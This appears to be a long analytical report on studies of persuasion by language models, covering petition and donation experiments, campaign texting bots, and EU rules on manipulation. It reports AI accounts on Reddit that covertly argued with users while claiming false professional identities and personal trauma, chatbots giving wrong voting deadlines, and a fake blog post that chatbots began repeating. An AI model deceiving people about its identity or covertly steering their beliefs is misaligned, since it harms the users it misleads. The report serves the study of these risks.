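The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. If 30 in every 100 people would have signed anyway, the second effect would bring that to about 50. Both effects are as large as or larger than many found in earlier experiments with face-to-face canvassing and messaging campaigns, although those experiments varied a lot.

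The first study also measured three other acts:

- **Donating:** people gave the organisation 8p more of their study bonus, which ranged from 50p to £4.
- **Staying loyal:** they were 11.3 points more likely to leave the money they had raised with the organisation when they could switch it to another charity.
- **Making an effort:** they clicked a button about two more times, out of a possible 100, to earn the organisation 3p per click. This effect depended on a single petition, about child poverty.

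The second study found a larger effect on signing than the first, but probably more than half of the difference came from something other than better persuasion strategies, such as newer models or different petitions, because the same information prompt raised signing by about 12 points in the first study and 16.2 in the second.

### Opinions and signatures came apart

The first study tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, made by combining five models with three kinds of prompt. The versions that raised support for the petition most did not also produce the most signatures, which they should have done if the same methods worked on opinions and actions. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero.

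These correlations compare versions of the conversation, not individuals. They don't mean that a person whose support rose was no more likely to sign.

The correlations are also imprecise because they rest on so few points. By my calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first study, and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. So the results don't rule out a fairly strong link between opinion and action, particularly in the second study.

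The evidence about information is more convincing. Versions that people rated as teaching them more also raised support more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies. The same ratings had a slight negative correlation with signing (−0.15 and −0.16), which could be due to chance. Measurement error in the ratings can't easily explain why they didn't predict signing, since they predicted support so well.

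The information prompt shows the same split. In the first study it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but it did no better on signing (about 12 points against 13). In the second study, telling the model to give facts about the issue was the best or nearly the best strategy for opinions and the worst for signatures. (The paper describes its rank on opinions both ways.)

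### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the split reflects the difference in politics between persuasion, which means changing the minds of people who disagree, and mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree to act. In exploratory analyses, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but raised signing mainly among those who had. The team concluded that the pattern wasn't explained by supporters' opinions already being near the top of the scale.

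Suppose two neighbours each talk to a language model about a petition to let asylum seekers work. One opposes the idea and rates it 2 out of 7. He learns that people who work pay tax and moves to 4, but he doesn't sign. The other already rated it 6 but had never acted on it. The model asks if she has two minutes now, and she signs, still at 6. Better facts might have moved him to 5, and a better reminder might have got more people like her to sign, but a model that improved at one wouldn't necessarily improve at the other.

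This doesn't explain why even the worst strategy raised signing by 16 points. Every persuasive conversation asked people to sign and kept their attention on the cause for several minutes, while the control group talked about something else. I suspect these shared features caused most of the increase. Neither study tested this by having a model simply describe the petition and ask people to sign it.

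### Eight ways to get a signature

The second study randomly assigned about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies, most of which came from research on turning good intentions into action.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Rise in signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
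| Commitment escalation | Win small agreements, then ask for bigger ones, up to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Stir empathy and outrage with vivid images of injustice | About 19* |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | About 19* |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | About 19* |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | About 19* |
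| Issue information | Give facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

*Average of these four strategies, calculated from the overall effect. Each fell between 16.2 and 20.6.

According to the paper's abstract, all eight strategies beat the one that was best at changing opinions, issue information. But issue information is one of the eight, so the claim can apply only to the other seven.

Some of the 7.5-point gap between the best and worst strategies is probably due to chance. If about half of the people in each group signed, each group's signing rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the highest and lowest of eight such rates would typically be about 4.5 points apart even if every strategy worked equally well. A statistical test shows that the strategies differed (P = 0.002), but the real differences are probably smaller than those in the table. The combined strategy's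 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions could easily be due to chance.

If most strategies are about equally good at getting signatures, there is little variation for opinion change to predict, which also makes the lack of correlation between the two less surprising. The strategies' effects on support varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

### Which strategies come close to manipulation?

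By Susser and colleagues' definition, all eight strategies are suspect, because the models hid their purpose. Other definitions separate them more.

Commitment escalation seems to me the method closest to manipulation. It relies on people's wish to stay consistent with what they just said, so a person may pledge to sign because they agreed to three smaller things, regardless of what they think of the petition. That fits El-Sayed and colleagues' description of exploiting a bias in a way that weakens a decision.

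Anticipated regret resembles an appeal to guilt, one of the cues Google DeepMind's judge checked for. Emotional activation could also count as manipulation, since El-Sayed and colleagues list stirring up negative emotions as a manipulative strategy. But they accept that relevant emotions belong in good reasoning. Asking someone to imagine a hungry child is a fair way to discuss child poverty, unless the image exaggerates the problem or how much the petition would help.

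Implementation intentions are least troubling for people who have already decided to sign, because the plan only helps them do what they want. But an undecided person who makes a plan to sign skips the question of whether to sign.

The results give a campaign little reason to choose the more troubling methods. Commitment escalation did no better than implementation intentions, and in the Google DeepMind trials, telling the model to manipulate produced no detectable increase in action.

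Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, used three language models to label the tactics in 1,017 earlier chats in which one person tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings to Save the Children. The types of strategy used explained very little of the variation in who donated. But 32.7% of people donated when the persuader used guilt, compared with 56.0% when the persuader didn't.

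Guilt may go with lower odds of giving because people turn to it after someone has refused. Petrova and colleagues still found lower odds after adjusting for how positive and interested the other person seemed, but the persuader's tactics may have affected those reactions too. The labels are also uncertain, since all three models agreed on guilt in only 16 conversations, although each model's labels showed a gap of about 23 points. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which guilt made people more likely to agree, so its effect may depend on how the persuader uses it.

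Another test of these strategies is whether people stand by their actions after learning how the model influenced them. In their book experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which titles the chatbot had promoted, then again offered people the choice between their book and a dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the groups that a model had tried to persuade, and by 1 point in the search group. Most people who had kept a book chose it again. Researchers could also ask petition signers, after the debriefing, whether they want to remove their names.

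### Facts that raised money

The fourth study in the expert comparison seems to contradict the petition results, because a model using facts persuaded people to act and did much better than professionals.

The professionals were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 chatted by text with people who could give any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity. The study had 2,888 participants, including a control group, and the persuasive conversations lasted a median of ten minutes.

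People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. The difference was 14.7 points (interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15p per person. Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did, but neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

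The two studies are compatible because they used different kinds of facts. In the petition study, the prompt that did worst at getting signatures told the model to give evidence about the issue, such as how many children live in poverty. Claude's prompt told it to explain what a donation achieves, such as what a small gift could buy for a child. The petition study also tested this strategy, called impact information, which gives people a reason to act as well as a reason to care. It did better there than issue information.

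The donation study also tested only one AI strategy. Claude with this prompt raised more than the canvassers, but the study doesn't show that facts raise more than emotional appeals or requests for a commitment. Claude might have done as well with another prompt. Its speed and the length of its messages probably helped too, as they did in the opinion studies, and the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces.

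People's ratings of the conversations don't show which part mattered. They rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including emotion and regret. The biggest gaps were in making a plan (15.0 points) and building up commitment (12.6), compared with 10.3 for showing the impact of a gift. Claude may have used more than facts, or people who felt convinced may have rated it highly on everything.

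An AI's advantage over human writers was much smaller in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, where both were limited to 280 characters. GPT-4.5 and the human writers wrote social media posts for real charities, and readers divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more in both experiments. The human writers were students trained in behavioural science in one experiment and paid members of the public in the other; none were professional fundraisers. The result fits the idea that a model's advantage in conversation comes partly from how much it can write, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

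### Small acts by paid participants

Signing a petition took these participants a minute or two and required an email address, and the donors gave away part of a bonus they had only just received. Vaccinating a child or volunteering every week is a much bigger decision, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their results may not apply to such decisions. Reasons might matter more in bigger decisions, since someone who has to give up a weekend has more cause to ask whether the campaign is worth it, but the petition experiments can't show that.

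The choice of petitions also limits the conclusions about mobilisation. The petitions came from established organisations, and many of the causes, such as protecting trees or helping disabled children, are easy to support, so the models had plenty of sympathetic people to mobilise. If most participants had opposed a petition, getting signatures would probably have depended more on changing their minds, and information about the issue might have worked better.

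The participants had also agreed to talk to a model and were paid for their time, whereas people with a real petition have to find their own audience. The Italian news agency AGI reports in *L'IA allunga le petizioni online, ma non porta più firme* (2026) on a Cornell University study of 1.5 million Change.org petitions. The site's AI writing tool made petitions longer but no more likely to reach ten signatures. The tool edited text and didn't talk to anybody, so the study provides little evidence about how well chatbots persuade. But the study's first author, Isabel Corpus, points out that people usually come to a petition because someone they trust has shared it, and suspects that people who hand the writing to an AI may be less motivated to share their petitions.

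## How much of this carries over from paid studies to the world?

Unlike researchers who pay their participants, a campaign has to find its own listeners, and most of the people it contacts will ignore it. A rough model of its influence multiplies four things:

influence = people reached × share who stay in the conversation × effect on those who stay × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% of them get into a conversation with its chatbot. The conversation makes those people 2 percentage points more likely to vote for the candidate, and a third of that change survives until polling day:

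1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.02 × ⅓ ≈ 113 votes

The example is invented, but its numbers are based on published figures. The 1.7% comes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which reports how many people conversed with one congressional candidate's chatbot in 2026. The other two figures are rounded from the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues. The table shows what happens when only one number changes.

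| Change to the example | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| None | 113 |
| Effect doubles, to 4 points | 227 |
| The whole effect lasts | 340 |
| Effect rises fivefold, to 10 points | 567 |
| Everyone who gets a text has the conversation | 6,667 |

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the total, so the tightest limit on this campaign is the number with the most room to grow. That is the share who stay, which could in principle rise almost sixtyfold, while the share that lasts can only triple. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about digital media in general, where the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive the message is.

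The model is built on the assumption that people who answer a campaign's text respond like paid participants, which is probably false. Supporters may be more likely to reply, and a chatbot can't win over somebody who already agrees. The same bias might help with signatures and donations, since signing in the petition experiments increased mainly among people who already supported the cause.

### How long the change lasts

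Researchers have gone back to participants after four of the main sets of experiments.

| Experiments | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Conspiracy theories | Two months | No measurable decay |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | American presidential candidates | A month or more | About a third |
| British experiments (2025) | Policy issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
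| Expert comparison (2026) | Policy issues | Median of ten months | 14% (12.9 pp fell to 1.9 pp) |

According to Vanguard, David Rand gave reporters a slightly higher figure for Britain, saying that about half of the effect remained after a month. He also pointed out that social scientists seldom find any effect that lasts a month.

The ten-month figure comes from a September 2026 survey in which 2,782 people rated their issues again. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered this follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to come back as people who had talked to a human. The interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the effect is small but probably real.

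Persuasive effects don't seem to fade at a constant rate. If a 12.9-point effect lost 60% of its size every month, about a thousandth of a point would remain after ten months (12.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), but 1.9 points remained in the survey. Most of the loss may come in the first weeks, after which the small remainder fades slowly. The figures come from different experiments with different models, so this is only a guess.

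Debunking conspiracy theories has an unusually lasting effect, and nobody has tested why. One possibility is that people who learn why a piece of evidence is weak seldom hear anyone defend it afterwards, whereas voters who warm to a candidate in September keep hearing the other side's case until November.

### Is a lasting change a reasoned one?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that careless answers or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain effects that last for months. That seems right. Lasting effects are also some evidence that the persuasion doesn't come from pressure that works only while the persuader is present, such as a companion app's plea not to leave.

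A lasting change in belief isn't strong evidence that people reasoned well, because someone who accepts an invented statistic can believe it for years if nobody corrects it. The experiments in which models argued people into conspiracy theories can't show how long such beliefs last, because the researchers had to correct them within minutes.

A persuasive effect that fades doesn't prove that the persuasion was illegitimate, since people convinced by a fair case for a tram line can change their minds after hearing a fair case against it. A more useful follow-up would ask people why they hold their current view, then check whether their reasons were true and whether they came from the conversation.

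Momentary pressure can also have permanent results if it leads someone to act. A donation or petition signature still counts even if the person changes their mind a month later. A campaign's obvious response to fading effects is to start the conversations late. A chatbot suits this better than volunteers because it can hold thousands of conversations in a day.

### Cheaper per voter, but harder to scale

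Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated what chatbot persuasion costs in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes their two experiments. In the first, they divided 5,150 people at random among four groups:

- **Placebo:** people watched a video that had nothing to do with immigration.
- **Human advocate:** people watched a three-minute video of a teacher giving a personal reason for supporting an immigration policy.
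- **Chatbot posing as a human:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the policy.
- **Chatbot identified as an AI:** the same model argued for it openly.

The video and both chatbots changed people's views, and the team found no differences between their effects, either immediately afterwards or five weeks later. In the second experiment, on tuition fees for illegal immigrants, transgender people's access to restrooms, and the minimum wage, the human videos did about as well as the chatbots or slightly better.

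The team then estimated through simulations that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Simon notes that the estimate includes the price of reaching people. But the team concluded that traditional methods currently scale better.

The worked example helps to explain how the cheaper method can change fewer minds. Suppose each text costs 3 cents, again an invented figure. The million texts cost $30,000, or about $88 for each of the 340 people whose voting intention changes at first. Nearly all of that money goes on texting the 983,000 people who never talk to the chatbot. Spending more would win few extra converts, because the campaign has already texted everybody. An advert seen by 600,000 people changes the voting intention of 600 of them, even if the average shift is only 0.1 points.

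Computing costs are a minor obstacle by comparison. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда* summarises a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, who thinks a moderately funded campaign could run persuasive bots for several weeks on about $50,000 of computing, but might struggle to keep voters talking.

Chen and colleagues used a model from 2024. Newer models are more persuasive to people who stay in the conversation, but that doesn't by itself get more people to reply.

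### Campaign chatbots in 2026

Early attempts to reach voters this way went badly. In 2024 Matthew Diemer, a congressional candidate in Ohio, tried an AI phone system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice describe itself as an AI volunteer, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*.

Text messages have done better. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that a human usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. One vendor, Convos, helped 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many.

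Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. That means 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a conversation about as long as those in the experiments. By the time Santalucia spoke to CBS News, the firm had sent more than 3 million texts and held more than 35,000 conversations, or a little over one for every hundred texts. These rates are low even though vendors have an incentive to report good figures.

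Vector trained its agents in deep canvassing, the least persuasive of the eight prompts in the British experiments. This may still be a reasonable choice. Participants in the experiments were paid for their time, so keeping them talking gave a method little advantage. When people can hang up at any moment, a chatbot that listens may persuade less per conversation but make up for it by having more conversations. Santalucia described a woman who, after half an hour or more, told an agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never told anyone.

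Campaigns also want to learn from these chats whom to contact again, which the model leaves out. Convos scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate. Ace Parsi, the West Virginia candidate whose chatbot had the 1.7% conversation rate, phoned voters the tool had marked as strongly opposed.

### Why has nobody seen the effect?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in politics and on social media, finds none, and concludes that the results of the studies don't carry over to the real world. The argument rests mainly on these observations:

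- **Adverts:** American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly.
- **Polls:** if AI messaging had changed minds late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.
- **Chatbots:** few voters talked to the texting bots.
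- **Influence operations:** OpenAI's first report on covert foreign campaigns that used its models described five. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such a campaign spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

The evidence about adverts has little bearing on the experiments, because people watch an AI-generated video as they would any other advert, while the large effects in the laboratory came from conversations full of claims. Comparing polls with election results is also an imprecise test, because polls miss for many reasons and a four-point error could hide a small AI effect.

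The low number of conversations is more telling, but it suggests that the missing evidence is what the laboratory results predict when so few people take part. If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had been with a different voter and had worked exactly as in the American election experiment, they would have changed the voting intentions of about 700 people, spread over every race the firm worked on, which is too few to notice in an election result.

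Simon accepts that models are persuasive, but he thinks persuading someone is easier than getting their attention or making the change last. His view fits the numbers better than Tadepalli's flat "no".

Tadepalli's stronger point is that people who volunteer for a study give the model their attention and trust it by default. Tadepalli also suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly, which is less convincing, since the conspiracy experiments shifted the views of committed believers. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that people who would never opt in may respond differently, and that their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

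### What it would take to detect one

A campaign could measure the effect by texting a random half of its list and comparing the two halves afterwards. But the texts would change voting intention across everyone contacted by only 0.034 points on average (1.7% of 2 points). In a close race, where individual votes vary by about 50 points around the average, the standard formula for sample size gives:

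n = 2 × 7.84 × 50² ÷ 0.034² ≈ 34 million voters in each half

No campaign has a list that long. A better design would randomise only the people who reply, giving half of them the persuasive chatbot and half a neutral one. The expected difference would be the full 2 points, and the campaign would need about 9,800 people in each group. At a 1.7% reply rate, it could recruit both groups by sending about 1.2 million texts. Vector held enough conversations for such a test, provided enough voters answered a survey afterwards. Vendors have given reporters figures on replies and the length of chats, but these don't measure whether voters changed their minds.

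AI persuasion is also hard to observe from outside. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that only the user sees a private chat, so watchdogs and journalists can't criticise it as they would a misleading billboard. Vendors told KERA News that their political clients don't want publicity. In 2024, three companies told reporters that campaigns would buy their tools only if the public never found out.

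Covert operations are even harder to count. Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, and their evidence includes a September 2026 threat report from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. But an AI company can report only the misuse it catches on its own service, so an operation that runs an open model on its own computers would not appear in such a report.

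Poor detection can't explain all of the missing evidence, because secrecy can hide who is using a chatbot but not a large shift in votes. If bots were already talking to tens of millions of voters and moving them as far as they move paid participants, somebody would probably have noticed odd election results or a flood of messages. The lack of such reports is evidence against large effects so far, but very weak evidence against small ones.

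### A covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested persuasive models on people who had not agreed to take part. The team ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The team told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The team withdrew its draft paper, so there is no published estimate of how well the comments worked.

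The moderators released the comments, however, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts. The accounts worked like this:

1. Another language model read the user's posting history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The system used these guesses in one of its three conditions.
2. A model wrote 16 possible replies. In a second condition the writer received no such guesses, and in a third it was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas.
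3. A language model acting as judge compared the replies in a knockout contest.
4. The account posted the winner after a random delay.

The models were also instructed not to prioritize ethical considerations. The table gives the share of comments in which Jaidka and Ahmed found each tactic.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the user | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
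| Conceded a point or agreed in part | 72.6% |
| Appealed to first-hand experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to the user's identity or that of a group | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity for the account | 42.9% |

The invented identities included professional roles and personal trauma. These claims were all false, since a language model has no job or past, which makes them deception under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. The account holders also hid what they were doing. Compared with human commenters on the same forum, the models appealed to authority more often, were more combative, and relied more on outside sources than on experience.

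Three-quarters of the Reddit comments cited something, so they too contained the kind of facts that accounted for much of the persuasion in the laboratory. But they mixed those facts with false testimony, which participants in the political experiments mostly didn't face, and we can't tell from the analysis which part changed minds. Nor can we tell whether the guesses about users helped, because the archive doesn't record which comments came from which condition. The analysis also labels many vivid examples as triggers for biased thinking, a label that would apply to plenty of honest human arguments.

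The accounts also had no trouble finding people to engage with during the four months they posted. Everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has already asked for an argument, so the share of people willing to engage was presumably much higher than for a cold text message. Users' posting histories were also public. A covert persuader who joins existing conversations can avoid much of the difficulty that campaigns have in getting people to engage with their texts.

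### When nobody sets out to persuade

General-purpose chatbots have even less difficulty getting attention, because the user starts the conversation. Two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information, according to a survey cited in AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026).

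Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about an election, and its answers push them towards one candidate by 0.2 points, a tenth of the effect in the texting example. Again a third of the change lasts:

1,000,000 × 1 × 0.002 × ⅓ ≈ 667 votes

That is nearly six times as many as the persuasive chatbot won, with a much weaker push. This comparison assumes the chatbot nudges everyone in the same direction. If it nudges some people left and others right, the effects cancel out.

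Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion in this kind of everyday chat. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations into questions, and had five models answer them in 6,000 simulated conversations. For comparison, they told the models to persuade in some conversations and gave them little instruction in the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, then checked the answers against a list of 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies from conversations without an instruction to persuade.

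The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of replies. A model that gave a reason for its answer was counted as persuading. The result shows that models nearly always explain their answers, but not that they changed anyone's mind, because the users were simulated.

Of 372 popular Reddit comments that people wrote on the same posts, 63.4% used a persuasion technique, and only 22.6% used a logical appeal. People relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony than the models did. So the factual, reasoned style that persuaded participants in the experiments seems to be how these models normally write. Part of the difference may be due to length, since a long reply has more room for every technique.

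Chatbot errors can influence an election without persuading anybody. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on tests of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were too late. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used its programming interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results from the ordinary website.

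Estimates of the error rate vary widely. The nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40%, according to AFP. The two used different questions and probably different standards, so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots.

Mistakes about deadlines affect supporters of every party, but skewed recommendations may hurt some parties more than others. When the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots on 15 parties before the country's 2025 election, they steered users to the same two parties in 56% of interactions. In Hungary in 2026, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe gave ChatGPT a detailed profile of a voter who agreed with the opposition party Tisza, and ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of tests, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another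 study says AI is bad for elections*. The researchers found no sign that anyone had engineered this, and suggested that Tisza may have been under-represented in the training data because it rose rapidly after 2024. They didn't claim that the recommendations affected the election result.

Outsiders can also try to shape chatbots' answers. Dustin Lloyd, a Missouri candidate, found that chatbots barely mentioned his priorities, so he published a carefully structured question-and-answer page, and they began to describe his policy goals. That is ordinary campaigning, but the method also works for falsehoods. A BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes on a fake blog post naming himself the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Digital Trends reports that within 24 hours ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating parts of it, while Claude did not.

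## How do laws and safety tests treat persuasion by information?

Most rules that lawmakers and AI developers have written about AI influence target manipulation. They may not cover a chatbot that changes votes by supplying facts, even if it is more persuasive than one that uses guilt or fear. The European Union's AI Act is an example.

Suppose a vendor builds a chatbot for a candidate in an EU country's parliamentary election. The chatbot texts voters, tells them that it is an AI, and argues for the candidate. In ten minutes it makes 35 claims. Four are wrong, the rest are accurate, and none counts against the candidate.

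### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of subliminal techniques and of "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of this ban, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment added two bans, effective 2 December 2026, covering sexual images of people who haven't consented and child sexual abuse material, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

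The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in 2025. They divide it into four conditions, and a system breaks the law only if it meets all of them:

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
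4. This causes "significant harm", or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, because it carries the Act's highest fines. It also says the ban does not cover "lawful persuasion". It describes manipulation as mostly covert and often exploiting psychological weaknesses. By contrast, it says persuaders are open about their aims, give people relevant and accurate information, and help them judge it for themselves. They may appeal to emotion as well as reason.

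The campaign bot clearly meets the first condition and may meet the second. The Commission is usually lenient towards systems that make things up by accident if the company has warned users and built in safeguards. But this leniency doesn't cover sensitive contexts, and the Commission gives elections as an example. The four wrong claims might therefore count as deceptive even if nobody intended them. The accurate claims could also be a problem, because the guidelines borrow from consumer law. There, the EU's top court has held that accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision, which seems very similar to paltering.

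The third condition is harder to meet because the impairment has to be substantial, and authorities would usually judge it by the bot's effect on an average member of the group it targets. Conversations in the American election experiment changed few voting intentions, so an average voter would probably have voted the same way without the chat.

The fourth condition, significant harm, is probably not met. The main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and voting for a different candidate is none of these. The Commission accepts that such harms can combine with wider damage to society, but it still requires significant effects on individuals, so a bot could tip a close election without harming any voter in this sense.

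So the ban very probably doesn't cover the bot. But the bot doesn't fit the Commission's description of persuasion either, because the bot leaves out everything that would help a voter judge the candidate's weaknesses. Most campaign leaflets wouldn't fit that description, for the same reason. The guidelines are fairly clear about honest advisers and harmful manipulators, but much less clear about one-sided advocates.

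### Election rules that ignore technique

The Act also covers the bot whatever its methods, because its list of high-risk uses includes AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's votes, in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The list leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as campaign-planning software. The European Commission's *Recital 62* cites the risks of outside interference with the right to vote and of damage to democracy as the reasons.

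High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must assess and manage the risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. A provider can avoid these duties by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. That exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, as campaign chatbots that score each voter's support from 0 to 100 seem to do.

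The Commission's draft guidelines classify a system as high-risk based on its intended use. They don't require proof that it influenced anybody, according to EPD (2026), a paper from the European Partnership for Democracy. They also exclude general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against use for influencing elections. An ineffective campaign bot would therefore be high-risk, while an ordinary chatbot that slightly favours one party would not, even if it moved more votes because of its far larger audience.

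The rule also covers only voting. It would not apply to a bot that argued for a new tram line or asked people to sign a petition, unless the question was on a ballot. It would not apply to most of the policy conversations in the British experiments either.

The duties also do not apply yet, because the July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cooley explains. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A vendor that launches its bot before that date and makes no significant design changes could avoid the duties for years.

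Since 2 August 2026, AI systems that talk to people have had to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. The European Commission expects such rules to reduce deception and manipulation (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). They would do little to weaken this bot, because it already complies and AI labels made little difference in the labelling experiment. The disclosure rule also doesn't require the bot to say that it is trying to change the voter's mind.

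The EU's political advertising regulation goes further, because it requires political adverts to be labelled as political. Under it, campaigns may use personal data to target adverts online only if they collected it from the people concerned and have their explicit consent, and they may not profile people using especially sensitive data.

These limits protect privacy, but they wouldn't make the bot much less persuasive. Personal data added little to its persuasiveness in the British experiments, and a campaign can send a voter 35 claims without knowing anything about her.

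### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that build the underlying models can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks under this chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

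The Code defines harmful manipulation more broadly than Article 5 and doesn't require that any one person suffer significant harm. It covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The methods it lists include persuasion as well as deception and personalised targeting. It singles out multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

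A developer whose model could run the campaign bot for millions of voters would therefore have reason to assess that use. Whether it counts as harmful manipulation depends on whether 35 selected claims "distort" a voter's beliefs, and people who disagree about paltering will disagree about that too.

The Code also has little effect on small models. In the British experiments, a reward model made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A campaign could run such a model on its own computers, and the Code wouldn't require the developer of a model that small to assess manipulation.

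### What developers test for

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of capability at which the company looks for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

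The human trials by Akbulut and colleagues are part of this work, and the company published earlier results from them in Gemini 3 Pro's model card and its framework report. The trials count both manipulative cues and changes of mind because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release, but most harm to users appears later.

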